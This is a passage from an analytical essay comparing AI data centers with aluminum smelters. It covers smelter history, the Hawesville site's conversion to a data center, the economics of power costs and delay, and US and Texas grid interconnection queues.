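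Power was only one cause. Hanners also blames weak demand and the strong dollar for the losses of the 1980s, and cites an analyst who considered the dollar the main cause. After January 2015, US aluminum output fell by more than half in little more than a year. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. primary aluminum production remains low despite slow increase in prices* (2017) attributes this to an initial fall in metal prices, high wages, a strong dollar and electricity that cost more than in Canada or Russia. By 2017 aluminum prices had almost recovered, but production was still low.

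Cheap shale gas didn't bring the industry back either. Evans told Hotter that several companies tried to build or restart smelters on long-term gas contracts, but gas producers wouldn't commit for more than seven to ten years, and a smelter needs to run for decades. Tariffs have also done little so far. The United States put a 25 percent tariff on aluminum in March 2025 and doubled it for most countries by June. The average US price rose 38 percent that year, but output fell 2 percent, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Aluminum in December 2025* (2026).

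Producers can restart an idle potline within months when aluminum prices are high, but a new smelter takes much longer. According to the U.S. Geological Survey (2026), Emirates Global Aluminium and Century Aluminum announced a joint plan in January 2026 for a 750,000-tonne smelter in Oklahoma, with construction due to begin late that year and first metal expected before the end of the decade. The smelter would more than double US output.

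### Where the output went

The table combines figures from Hotter, Merrill, the International Aluminium Institute's *Industry structure* and S&P Global. Output is in millions of tonnes, with shares of the world total in brackets.

| Year | World | China | Gulf and Middle East | North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 12.0 | no figure | no figure | 5.0 (42%) |
| 2000 | 24.7 | 2.8 (11%) | no figure | 6.0 (24%) |
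| 2021 | 67.2 | 39 (58%) | 5.9 (9%) | 3.8 (6%) |
| 2025 | 73.8 | 44.2 (60%) | 6.8 (9%) | 4.0 (5%) |

Nappi's production shares include both China and the Soviet Union as early as 1960, so Hotter's claim that China, the Middle East and Russia made no aluminum in 1973 can't be right. China's output was certainly small, though.

North America made more aluminum in 2000 than in 1973, because Canada's output grew by more than American output fell, but its share of the world total fell by almost half. Over those 27 years, the industry shifted away from North America mainly because production grew faster elsewhere. North American output didn't fall well below its 1973 level until later.

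In the 1980s aluminum output grew most in Australia, Canada and a group of developing countries. Output in Brazil, Venezuela, Bahrain, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates rose from 850,000 tonnes in 1980 to more than 1.8 million by the end of the decade. Canada's share of the world total rose from 6.7 to 9 percent, which works out to nearly half a million more tonnes. Together these gains exceeded the fall in Japan's output since its peak.

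The Northwest closures of 2001 come closest to a pure relocation of production. US output fell by more than a million tonnes in one year, but world output hardly changed, because Canada, China, Mozambique and other countries made more. The average US price of aluminum fell from 75 cents a pound in January to 64 cents in December, so buyers were not competing for scarce metal. Weak demand also helped offset the lost output, as American shipments of aluminum products dropped 12 percent that year.

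New locations can lose their cheap power too. Mozambique's Mozal smelter, which helped replace the Northwest's output in 2001, shut down in March 2026 because its owners couldn't get a competitive long-term power contract. The same month, the war with Iran disrupted energy supplies and shipping in the Gulf, and Iranian attacks damaged smelters in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. In May, S&P Global reported that the International Aluminium Institute believed no other region could quickly make up for a loss of this size.

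World aluminum output was only 0.6 percent lower in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, even though Gulf output was down 30 percent, according to institute data in the Russian trade journal Металлургический бюллетень (Metallurgical Bulletin, 2026). The Gulf's share of world output was 9 percent, so its losses alone would have cut world output by about 2.7 percent. Producers elsewhere made up roughly three-quarters of that loss, although some of their growth would have happened anyway.

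### Did expensive power slow the whole industry?

World aluminum output grew much more slowly after 1973, and even more slowly in the 1980s. The growth rates below use world totals from Nappi, Hotter and the International Aluminium Institute. These sources may count the communist countries differently, so the first two rates are especially rough.

| Period | World output at start and end (million tonnes) | Growth per year |
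|---|---|---|
| 1966–1973 | 7.2 to 12.0 | 7.6% |
| 1973–1980 | 12.0 to 16.1 | 4.3% |
| 1980–1988 | 16.1 to 17.2 | 0.8% |
| 1988–2000 | 17.2 to 24.7 | 3.1% |
| 2000–2021 | 24.7 to 67.2 | 4.9% |

If aluminum output had kept growing at 4.3 percent a year after 1980, it would have reached about 22.5 million tonnes in 1988 instead of the actual 17.2 million. Nappi found that the industry also slowed relative to the economy, growing twice as fast as GDP in the 1960s but more slowly than GDP by 1990.

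Aluminum prices help show whether expensive power or weaker demand held back production. If expensive power had limited supply while buyers still wanted more metal, scarcity would have raised the price, whereas weaker demand would have lowered it.

After inflation, the price of aluminum fell by about 2 percent a year from 1945 to 1972, then rose in the 1970s. Hanners attributes the reversal to the energy shocks and growing energy demand. The price dropped in the early 1980s, as world demand for aluminum fell 12 percent between 1980 and 1983. Nappi says the 1982 recession left prices barely covering the average costs of the most efficient producers. Those producers generally had cheap power, so a shortage of it can't explain why they were struggling.

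Several of the places that wanted smelters had plenty of electricity. Utilities had begun large dams and nuclear stations in the mid-1970s and finished them just as demand for electricity slumped. Quebec estimated its surplus in 1984 at more than 50 TWh. If that was an annual figure, it was enough to make about 3.2 million tonnes of aluminum, nearly three times Japan's peak output. Quebec offered new smelters at least half off the long-term rate for their first five years, and said it had no choice because Australia and Brazil were making equally attractive offers. Resources noted that countries tended to match one another's concessions, which could speed up the industry's move.

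Demand was weak, partly because aluminum beverage cans had already taken over much of their market and vinyl was replacing aluminum siding on houses. The world economy was also using less aluminum for each dollar of output. Expensive energy probably contributed to some of this by making aluminum more expensive relative to other materials and helping to bring on the recessions, so its effect on total aluminum production is hard to separate completely from the effect of weak demand. But in the 1980s, producers with cheap power could have made much more aluminum if they had been able to sell it at a profit.

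Recycling explains another part of the slowdown. Outside the communist countries, aluminum consumption grew 27 percent between 1980 and 1988, while primary production grew only 8 percent. Production from scrap grew 40 percent, which added about 1.5 million tonnes to annual output, compared with 1 million from smelters. Changes in stocks can account for most of the remaining difference. Recycling aluminum takes about 6 percent of the energy needed to make new metal, so the market could keep growing with little extra electricity. Flat smelter output in the 1980s therefore overstates the slowdown in aluminum use.

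In the 1990s the world again had too much aluminum. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its former smelters sent the West aluminum equal to about 10 percent of world supply, and prices fell to about $1,000 a tonne. In 1994 the United States, Russia, the European Union, Canada and Australia signed an agreement to cut capacity.

World aluminum output didn't return to its 1970s growth rate until after 2000, about two decades after rapid growth ended. The figures are too far apart in time to identify the exact year. Even then, average growth stayed well below the 7.6 percent of 1966 to 1973.

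China accounted for about 85 percent of the increase in world aluminum output between 2000 and 2021. It had cheap coal, and its local governments owned many of the power plants and smelters. Evans told Hotter that the smelters kept producing even when it made no economic sense. In the rest of the world, output grew from about 22 to 28 million tonnes, or 1.2 percent a year.

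## Is an AI data center like an aluminum smelter?

An AI data center can draw as much power as an aluminum smelter, through the same lines. At Hawesville, Kentucky, a data center is replacing a smelter that closed when its electricity became too expensive. The data center will buy power in the same wholesale market, which it can afford because electricity is a much smaller part of its costs.

### From smelter to data center at Hawesville

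Hawesville was Century Aluminum's largest smelter in the United States. Its five potlines, or rows of connected pots, could make about 250,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, including high-purity metal for military aircraft. Wittbecker (2022), in *Century Hawesville Curtailment, Another Casualty of Energy Volatility*, blames the closure on day-ahead pricing. The plant bought electricity at market prices set one day in advance, so it had no protection when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. In June 2022 Century Aluminum (2022) announced that the plant's power cost had more than tripled from its historical average. The company laid off most of the roughly 600 workers and expected to restart the plant within nine to twelve months.

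It never did. On February 2, 2026, Century sold the site to TeraWulf, a data-center developer, for $200 million and a 6.8 percent stake in the business that will own the data center, according to Century Aluminum's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The cash alone comes to about $267,000 an acre for 750 acres of rural Kentucky, so TeraWulf was clearly paying for more than land. Five high-voltage circuits already ran to the smelter and could deliver 482 MW. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that these lines will speed up construction, because new ones can take years to build.

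In July the AI company Anthropic leased the campus for 20 years, for about $19 billion in total (Quartz, 2026). The site will have 401 MW of IT power, the first of it due in late 2027 and the rest in 2028. If TeraWulf keeps to that schedule, the site will start operating less than two years after its purchase.

Century idled the smelter in 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT set off the AI boom, so data centers did not outbid it then. By 2026 the economics were different. *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts* (Home, 2026) put the full US price of aluminum at $5,300 a tonne that February, including a $2,290 premium over the London price, largely due to tariffs. In an energy plan filed with the state, TeraWulf (2026) expects a 3 percent tax on its electricity at Hawesville to raise about $7 million a year. That implies an annual power bill of about $233 million,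 or $55 per MWh at full load.

At that price, a smelter using 14 MWh per tonne would spend $770 on power for each tonne, or 15 percent of what American buyers were paying for the metal. A smelter already running could probably have afforded that. Century's other Kentucky smelter, Sebree, buys power at market prices plus transmission costs, according to Century Aluminum's *Commitments and Contingencies*, and is still open.

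Home reports that Alcoa would need around $100 million and a couple of years to restart one 54,000-tonne line in Indiana. At the same cost per tonne, restarting all of Hawesville would cost about $470 million, and the investment would pay off only if the tariffs lasted. Century could instead have $200 million from TeraWulf immediately. The owners of the Columbia Falls smelter faced a similar choice in 2001, when they could earn more by giving up their power than by using it to make aluminum.

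### What a gigawatt of data center costs

TeraWulf expects to spend $3.5 to $4.0 billion on buildings and site equipment at Hawesville, and Anthropic will spend about $10 billion on servers. Together, that is $28 to $29 billion per gigawatt for a 482 MW connection. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) uses $30 billion. Costs vary with the chips, so the worked example below also uses $50 billion.

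A smelter costs far less to build per gigawatt than a data center. Emirates Global Aluminium announced its Oklahoma plant in May 2025 as a $4 billion project, according to S&P Global (2026). At the planned 750,000 tonnes a year, the plant would draw about 1.2 GW, which works out to $3.3 billion per gigawatt. The estimate predates Century joining the project and may be out of date, but even if the cost doubled, it would be less than a quarter of the data center's cost per gigawatt.

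Smelters also last much longer than AI servers, which may be worth replacing after about five years. Gary Elder, a local resident, worked at the Hawesville smelter for 40 years, and it was still running when he retired in 2015 (quoted in Niemeyer, 2026, *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*).

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its working life. Suppose servers last five years and buildings twenty, and servers make up 73 percent of the investment, as at Hawesville. Depreciation is then about $4.8 billion a year on a $30 billion site and $8.0 billion on a $50 billion one. The Oklahoma smelter's depreciation is $0.1 billion a year if its $4 billion cost is spread over 40 years.

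### If the price of power tripled

If the price of power rose from $50 to $150 per MWh, a 1 GW data center using 8.76 million MWh a year would pay $876 million more for power each year, which is 11 to 18 percent of its annual depreciation. Its combined cost of power and equipment would rise by 10 to 17 percent.

The same increase adds $1,400 to a smelter's cost of making a tonne of aluminum. Aluminum sold for $2,838.50 a tonne in London on December 1, 2026 (National Business Daily, 2026). At that price, the increase would equal about half of the smelter's revenue.

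The table uses the same assumptions. The range in the last column runs from the $50 billion site to the $30 billion one.

| Power price per MWh | Smelter's power cost per tonne | Share of London metal price | 1 GW data center's power cost per year | Share of power and equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $560 | 20% | $0.35 billion | 4–7% |
| $50 | $700 | 25% | $0.44 billion | 5–8% |
| $81 | $1,134 | 40% | $0.71 billion | 8–13% |
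| $115 | $1,610 | 57% | $1.01 billion | 11–17% |
| $150 | $2,100 | 74% | $1.31 billion | 14–22% |

At $150, a smelter selling at the London price would have about $740 left per tonne to pay for alumina, carbon anodes and workers.

The data-center shares are probably a little high, because they leave out interest and staff and are calculated as if the site always ran at full power. At Hawesville, rent is about $950 million a year, the servers lose about $2 billion in value, and power costs $233 million. Power is 7 percent of the total, or 8 percent if the rent already includes power. Epoch AI likewise found that chips cost roughly ten times as much as power in current frontier data centers.

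A smelter makes about $203 worth of aluminum, at the London price, from each megawatt-hour of electricity. A data center has to earn roughly $600 to $960 from the same electricity to cover its power and equipment costs. It can afford expensive electricity only if customers pay that much for its computing.

### Interruptions and shipping

A long power cut can freeze a smelter's pots, but an orderly shutdown doesn't cause similar damage to a data center's chips. Epoch AI points out that chip failures already stop large training runs and that operators have managed this quite successfully. Each idle hour at a 1 GW site still costs about $550,000 to $900,000 in depreciation, and people using a model can't simply wait until the next day.

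TeraWulf's contract lets the local utilities cut off the data center in a severe grid emergency before they cut off households and other rural customers. The smelter also signed a curtailment agreement, in 2014. Both kinds of plant can therefore help a strained grid by shutting off for an hour or two, but a data center can stay off longer without ruining its equipment.

Shipping costs should make data centers even easier to move than smelters. Smelters bring in alumina and ship out metal. An AI model's answer is usually a few kilobytes of text, which a fiber-optic cable can carry across a continent in a fraction of a second for almost nothing. But a data center has less to gain by moving to cheap power, because a price $30 per MWh lower would save a 1 GW site $263 million a year, only 3 to 5 percent of its power and equipment cost.

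### What smelters and technology companies pay

The Aluminum Association, the industry's US trade group, estimated that a new American smelter would need a power contract of at least 20 years at no more than $40 per MWh (Reuters, 2025). Alcoa's chief financial officer, Molly Beerman, gave a range of $30 to $40 in December 2025. American industrial customers paid an average retail price of $81 in 2024, according to *Strategic Loads* (Seo, 2026), a summary of a report by the energy-security group SAFE. Wholesale power averaged $48 in the first half of 2025, up 40 percent in a year, according to government figures reported by Aluminum Market Update.

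Beerman said data centers were paying more than $100. The Aluminum Association (2025) and Seo both say data centers can pay $115, a figure that appears to come from the association's own estimate of what Microsoft had agreed to pay. One company's price is weak evidence for an industry average, especially as both groups want government help for smelters. Hawesville's $55 is less than half as much. The figures can all be right, because a technology company has no reason to pay $115 where it can connect to the grid and buy at the market price. The higher price mainly shows how much a company will pay when it needs a particular supply.

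Smelters and data centers compete mostly over new supply. Beerman did not think Alcoa's existing smelters were competing directly with data centers, but said any new smelter would struggle against buyers who could pay so much more. The Oklahoma project was still negotiating its power contract in late April 2026, according to Canary Media (2026). Seo adds that smelters are also losing to data centers in the competition for grid connections.

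Old smelter sites have become valuable for the same reason. Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) reported that Alcoa has been trying to sell ten of them in the United States. A Bitcoin-mining company was expected to buy one in upstate New York.

### The price of a year's wait

If a 1 GW data center is finished and full of chips but its power arrives a year late, it loses $4.8 to $8.0 billion to depreciation while it sits idle. Paying $150 instead of $50 per megawatt-hour for power would take between five and nine years to cost as much.

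A developer can use this to work out how much more to pay for power that comes a year sooner:

extra price per MWh = cost of the delay ÷ (8.76 million MWh × years of paying the higher price)

The delay costs $36 to $61 per MWh over 15 years, the initial term of TeraWulf's power contract, or $109 to $182 per MWh over the five-year life of the chips. These figures exclude interest and lost profit, which would make the delay more expensive.

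They also assume the worst case, in which the company has already bought the chips. A developer who learns of the delay early enough can postpone the order and may get better chips for the same power a year later. The loss is then mainly a year's profit and the cost of the money tied up in the building.

The rent at Hawesville gives a more cautious figure for the cost of delay. Anthropic will pay the equivalent of about $2.0 billion a year per gigawatt of grid connection for a building without servers. At that rate, a year's delay would still cost more than two years of tripled power prices, though the landlord would lose less if the lease started and ended a year later. TeraWulf's $200 million cash payment for the site equals about eleven weeks of rent. The purchase could pay for itself quickly if the existing lines save even a few months, although rent is revenue, not profit.

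A smelter, by contrast, loses more from expensive power than from delay. If the $4 billion Oklahoma plant stood finished but idle for a year, depreciation and interest at 8 percent would cost about $420 million. Tripling its power price from $50 to $150 per megawatt-hour would add $1.05 billion a year to its costs. Leaving lost profit aside, its owners would do better to wait a year for cheap power than to pay the high price for six months.

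At present costs, AI data centers differ from aluminum smelters. Smelters depended on cheap electricity, while AI companies can pay a high price for it and lose more by waiting. But paying more doesn't always get AI companies power sooner.

### Where paying more stops helping

A company that bids high can get a grid connection or a place in a factory's production schedule, but in the short run it often takes that place from another buyer. TeraWulf could buy 482 MW of existing capacity because the Hawesville smelter had left it unused. If all ten of Alcoa's former sites had connections that large, they would provide less than 5 GW in total, about a third of what TrendForce expects the five largest North American cloud companies to add in 2026.

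Regulatory approval also takes time. TeraWulf signed its power contract on March 20, 2026, and Kentucky's utility regulator approved it on August 21. The five-month wait may not have delayed the project, since demolition went ahead in the meantime, but a higher power price would not have removed the need for a review. Epoch AI expects power problems to add months, not years, to construction times, partly because AI companies can pay for alternatives to an ordinary grid connection. The whole industry can rely on those alternatives only if their supply can grow too.

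A data center's ability to pay for power also depends on AI revenue. Once a company has bought its chips, it may keep running them even if sales are weak, because a site built to earn $600 per MWh can lose most of its revenue and still cover power at $50 per MWh. New sites are more vulnerable because investors must also expect to recover the cost of the chips, and an extra 10 to 17 percent in costs could lead them to cancel a project with thin margins.

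A long slump could also make data centers more like smelters. If servers sold for half as much and operators kept them for ten years instead of five, yearly depreciation on the $30 billion site would fall from $4.8 billion to $1.5 billion. Power would then be 23 percent of the combined cost at $50 and 47 percent at $150, the latter more than the roughly 40 percent Seo gives for a smelter. Developers would again have a strong reason to look for cheap power and much less reason to hurry.

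Households can also limit data-center growth, because they share the grid and often the same power market. Powell (2026) reports that wholesale capacity prices, which power plants receive for being available, rose 76 percent in a year at PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Shortages caused by data-center growth were a main reason.

Regulators have responded by making data centers pay more of their own costs. In August 2026, Kentucky's governor ordered developers to show how they would protect residential customers. Under its contract, TeraWulf must pay for all its electricity from the market and any new transmission equipment, plus more than $16 million a year in extra charges. The extra charges come to about $4 per MWh, far too little to deter an AI company. Ohio's regulator, PUCO, has told the utility AEP Ohio to buy power separately for data centers that use its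 default supply and to charge them the entire cost.

AI companies can accept such rules more easily than a refusal to connect them, but the rules don't fully protect other customers. At full load, Hawesville will use about 4.2 TWh a year from the regional market, and if supply doesn't grow to match, this will tend to raise prices for everyone who buys there. An environmental group's attorney also warned that Kentucky customers could have to pay for regional transmission. If bills keep rising, officials may restrict new connections, and offering to pay $115 per MWh won't help a developer unless it also brings new supply.

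## Why does connecting to the grid take years?

Most new data centers need a new grid connection, as do the power plants that would supply them, though a developer can sometimes buy an old smelter's connection. The median US power plant that connected in 2005 had waited less than 20 months, compared with 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Engineering studies take up much of that time, and developers slow the studies down by applying for far more connections than they will use. New power lines and transformers can then add years.

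### A power plant's path

A wind farm developer sends the grid operator a request with the plant's location and size, and pays a deposit. Many operators also require proof that the developer has the right to build on the land. The request then joins the generator queue. *Queued Up* (Seel, 2025) points out that the process dates from 2003, when the grid had fewer and larger power plants.

Engineers first carry out a system impact study. They model the grid at peak demand, add the wind farm, and calculate how much power would flow through each line. Electricity flows along every available path, so a new plant can overload a line many miles away. They repeat the calculation with one line or transformer out of service at a time, because the grid has to keep working when one of them fails.

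Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW and already carries 850 MW at the peak, and half the output of any new plant nearby would flow through it. Plant A, at 600 MW, would add 300 MW and overload the line, so the operator charges A $60 million to raise the limit to 1,500 MW. Plant B, a 400 MW plant that applied later, would add 200 MW. The model used for B's study already includes A's upgrade, so the line has enough room and B pays nothing.

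Then A's owner decides $60 million is too much and withdraws. Without the upgrade, B's 200 MW would push the line to 1,050 MW, so B has to pay the whole $60 million, or $300 per kilowatt. B's owner may withdraw too, which leaves the problem to whoever is next in the queue. Each withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies of the projects behind it.

Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised upgrade costs for an already operating 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million, or from $138 to $409 per kilowatt.

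Almost 40 percent of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came when developers saw the costs from the first study. Developers who accept the results go on to another study, which works out the physical connection and its price. Those who stay then sign an interconnection agreement. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months. After signing, the utility starts building. Testing follows, and the last step is energization, when the operator allows power to flow.

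Many grid operators now study plants in clusters and divide the cost of shared upgrades in proportion to the power each plant adds to the line. For a $60 million upgrade shared by two plants, one that adds 60% of the power would pay $36 million and the other $24 million. If ten equal plants shared the cost, each would owe $6 million, and one withdrawal would raise the others' bills to only $6.7 million. Clusters therefore reduce the number of restudies, but they do little to speed up construction of the line.

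### A data center's path in Texas

A developer who wants to build a 1 GW campus near Dallas applies to Oncor, the utility that owns the power lines there. Until 2026, the utility studied each large customer separately, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, reviewed the result. The engineers check the lines at peak demand, and they also need a dynamic model, which simulates how the site's equipment reacts in the first moments after a fault. If a gigawatt of servers switches to batteries at once after a fault, the grid has far too much power.

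ERCOT had designed this process for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. Each large project could invalidate the studies of others that were farther along (ERCOT, 2026), and redoing those studies caused more delay.

In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a new process that studies many large loads together. ERCOT calls the first group Batch Zero. To enter, a developer needed a qualifying earlier study and a dynamic model by July 10. ERCOT then puts each project in one of three classes:

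- Base load keeps the capacity that earlier studies gave it. (The term usually means the minimum demand on a grid, but not here.)
- Studied load shares whatever capacity is left, and may get all, some or none of what it asked for.
- Excluded load has to wait for the next batch, which opens to applications in summer 2027.

According to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to the Texas Senate by ERCOT's chief executive, a studied load must post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. ERCOT planned to tell each developer in spring 2027 how much power its site could draw each year from 2028 to 2032. Developers would have to commit by June, and ERCOT would publish the final plan for new lines that fall.

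On that schedule, a studied load that entered in July 2026 would wait at least a year and a half for its first power and perhaps about six years for its full amount. Customers who agree to cut their use when lines are full, or who generate some of their own power, may be able to connect sooner. Every large load must also pass a stability assessment and get ERCOT's final approval before it can switch on.

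### Why developers apply for power they may never use

In a first-come, first-served queue, a developer gains by applying early, even before finding a customer for the data center. A developer can also gain by applying for the same project in several places and building wherever the connection comes first. If every developer applied at five sites and built at one, the queue would be five times as long as the list of real projects. Works in Progress reports that developers withdrew 72 percent of the requests they had submitted since 2000. It also reports that longer waits and less predictable costs lead developers to submit more speculative requests, which make the waits even longer.

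The cost of holding a place in the queue is small compared with what it might save. If the $50 million security is refundable, posting it costs a developer about $4 million a year at 8 percent interest. At the rent Anthropic is paying in Hawesville, delaying a 1 GW data center by a year puts off about $2 billion of revenue. If the landlord never recovers that revenue, a second application is worth making even with a 1-in-500 chance of saving a year.

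Texas developers used to risk even less. In November 2025 Oncor held about $2.8 billion in collateral from large customers and power plants. Large customers alone had requested 226 GW two months earlier, so the collateral came to at most about $12,400 per megawatt. ERCOT's new amount per megawatt is four times as high, but still only about 0.2 percent of what a data center and its chips cost.

Checking developers' paperwork may filter projects better than requiring money. ERCOT checks a sample of projects for purchase orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with the companies that will use the computing. A Texas law also requires new rules on disclosing similar requests elsewhere in the state, and regulators have until December 2026 to finish them, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

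Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, mainly for power plants. Developers know better than a grid operator whether their projects will get permits, and their bids would reflect that, so an auction would probably be good at removing weak projects. If operators extended it to large loads, though, AI companies could outbid almost any factory, and a state might be reluctant to give up its factories' connections.

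### How many power plants are waiting

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, compiles the main national count of power plants waiting to connect. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, reports that the laboratory's preliminary figure for the end of 2025 was 2,130 GW, down from 2,290 GW a year earlier and 2,368 GW in 2023 (*State of the Markets 2025*, 2026). Interconnection.fyi, a company that works with the laboratory on the data, counts 1,971 GW.

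The queue became shorter mostly because developers gave up. Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025 queue changes* shows how its total changed during 2025:

2,273 GW + 481 GW added − 733 GW withdrawn − 50 GW that began operating = 1,971 GW

Developers withdrew almost 15 GW for every gigawatt that started operating. Berkeley Lab found that only about 13 percent of the capacity requested in the first two decades of the century was built. If the same share of the 2,130 GW in the queue were built, it would add 277 GW, far more than the world's data centers need now. But much of that would be solar, which provides little dependable power on a winter evening. Solar and batteries made up about three-quarters of the queue. Gas made up only 12 percent, although the amount of gas had risen 87 percent in a year.

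A queue can shrink even when the grid isn't connecting plants faster. The queue at PJM, the eastern grid operator, fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global. PJM had stopped taking new requests in 2022 while it worked through the old ones. When it reopened under new rules, 715 projects totaling more than 200 GW qualified for the first round of studies.

Waiting times show better signs of progress. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years in an earlier period. That is 58 months, slightly longer than the 55 months Works in Progress gives for 2023, though the two figures may not use the same data. The median also covers only plants that made it through the queue, most of which applied around 2021, so a developer can't use it to predict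 how long a request made today will take.

Between 2005 and 2023, the median wait grew by about 35 months, or two months a year. If AI data centers had to wait for new plants and that wait kept growing at the same pace, their capacity would double every 14.4 months instead of every 12. Even a return to the old trend would therefore slow growth only moderately, as long as the grid could eventually connect everything in the queue.

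Waits vary widely within the United States. Plants that reached construction in 2025 had spent an average of 2.9 years in ERCOT's queue, compared with more than seven in California and New York, according to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*. Works in Progress attributes much of ERCOT's shorter wait to a policy called connect and manage, which lets a plant start operating before the utility finishes every upgrade, provided it cuts its output when the lines are full. Other grids offer something similar, but developers have requested the slower, guaranteed service for 87 percent of the capacity in those queues, because only that service qualifies a plant to be paid for being available at peak demand.

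### How much of the Texas queue is real?

By June 2026, customers had asked to connect 474 GW of large loads to ERCOT's grid, where demand had never exceeded 85.5 GW. Data centers made up about 90 percent of the requested load, or about 427 GW. That is more than two and a half times what TrendForce expected all the world's data centers to need in 2026. At $30 billion per gigawatt, building the proposed data centers would cost nearly $13 trillion.

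The table follows Texas requests through the process. The first three rows come from Vegas, and the last two from lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a website that compiles ERCOT's slides.

| Stage | Date | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Requested a connection | June 2026 | 474 |
| Eligible for Batch Zero | July 2026 | about 205 |
| Eligible as base load, with up to 25 GW more undecided | July 2026 | 65 |
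| Approved to switch on | March 2026 | 9.0 |
| Operating | March 2026 | 3.9 |

Less than 1 percent of the requested power is in use, but most requests are too new to have become buildings, so this share doesn't show how many are fake. The queue was only 38 GW in September 2022, and it grew by 172 GW in March 2026 alone. If all 3.9 GW in operation came from the 2022 queue, about a tenth of that queue was running three and a half years later. Data centers also fill up gradually, so some of the approved 9.0 GW will come into use without any further approval.

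Requests to connect to Oncor's grid have grown faster than the company could build power lines. Planned data centers made up 59 GW of these requests in mid-2024, according to Utility Dive, and 210 GW by September 2025. In November 2026, WBAP's *Oncor Eyes Bigger Texas Grid Buildout* (2026) put them at 293 GW. Oncor told a Texas House committee that the 18 GW of requests from other customers would alone raise its peak demand by about 60 percent (Lloyd (2026), in *House State Affairs Interim Hearing on Data Centers*). This implies a current peak of about 30 GW, roughly a tenth of what data centers have requested.

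Utility Dive reported that Oncor had 298 GW of requests in August, of which only about 44 GW had qualified for Batch Zero. Oncor's executives said they remained confident in the demand, but utilities earn money by building lines, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. Oncor has been more cautious in its spending plans. Its $47.5 billion plan in August included nothing for Batch Zero, and by November it expected its next five-year plan to be about 20 percent larger.

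James Burke, who runs the power-plant owner Vistra, said in November that queues were overstated across the country and especially in Texas because developers were speculating (Howland (2026), in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra would benefit from high demand, so his claim is more convincing than the same complaint from an opponent of data centers.

Real demand is still very large. The *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* from Texas RE, which monitors the reliability of the Texas grid, counts 15.9 GW of new load with approved planning studies, equal to 19 percent of ERCOT's record peak. Another 51 GW was under review and could connect by the end of 2028. These counts can miss smaller sites. ERCOT knows of 157 planned data centers and cryptocurrency mines below its 75 MW threshold, totaling 8.8 GW.

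Texas may not be able to supply all of this, even with a long queue of new power plants. In June, ERCOT had requests to connect 463 GW of new plants, almost as much as the total requested for large loads. But 72 percent of that generating capacity was solar and batteries, and only 78 GW was gas, so Texas could still run short of power on a windless winter night.

### The Texas audit

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott called for a halt to new data-center connections until the state could check the projects' use of power, water and public money. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, missed its August 7 deadline for classifying requests. On August 20 regulators let it continue under a new schedule, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. ERCOT issued conditional classifications on September 3, according to a client update from the law firm Baker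 Botts (2026).

The audit examines how advanced hundreds of projects are, who owns them, and how they would affect the grid and nearby communities. ERCOT aims to file its report on December 10, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). ERCOT has already said that the Batch Zero study will miss its planned completion date of April 9, 2027. As of August, it had not set a new date.

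BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Much of that load probably wouldn't have needed power for years anyway. The audit most clearly harms 17 large loads, mostly data centers, that had passed every step except ERCOT's final approval and were due to start in 2026. Together they would use 6.6 GW, but only after about five years of growth, so a delay of a few months would at first hold back much less.

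If the audit removes duplicate and speculative requests, the remaining projects could get their studies sooner. Texas would then have a short delay in 2026 followed by a faster process. But this depends on the checks ending on time, and the state legislature could add more when it meets in early 2027.

### Power lines

A local connection is usually a few miles of line and a substation, often on land the developer already controls. A utility can often build one in a year or two once it has the equipment. A long-distance line is much harder to build because it crosses hundreds of properties and sometimes several states, and its costs fall on people who may never benefit from it.

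The Cardinal-Hickory Creek line between Iowa and Wisconsin is only about 100 miles long, but it took almost thirteen years to complete. MISO, the region's grid operator, approved it in December 2011 as one of 17 new lines. Its owners then spent more than six years choosing a route, consulting residents and preparing for environmental reviews before applying to Wisconsin's regulator in April 2018. Wisconsin approved the line in 2019 and Iowa in 2020.

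Construction of the transmission line began in 2021. Conservation groups had sued over its short crossing of a wildlife refuge on the Mississippi River, and the owners finished the eastern half while the case went on. The owners could not build the crossing until a land exchange with the federal government in May 2024. The whole line began carrying power that September.

Planning and permits therefore took about nine and a half years, and construction took a little over three, including the delay at the refuge. Several states and utilities also went to court over MISO's decision to spread the cost of all 17 lines across its region. They mostly lost in 2013, while the owners were still planning the route, so the dispute probably added little to the total time. When there is no agreed way to divide a line's cost, such a dispute can stop the project before anyone applies for a permit.

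Landowners can slow down power lines even in Texas, which is known for building them quickly. Oncor plans to spend about $5 billion on high-voltage lines in the Permian Basin, an oil region in West Texas. A public hearing on the lines in July 2026 lasted 15 hours, and the lieutenant governor and several senators then asked regulators to reject the applications.

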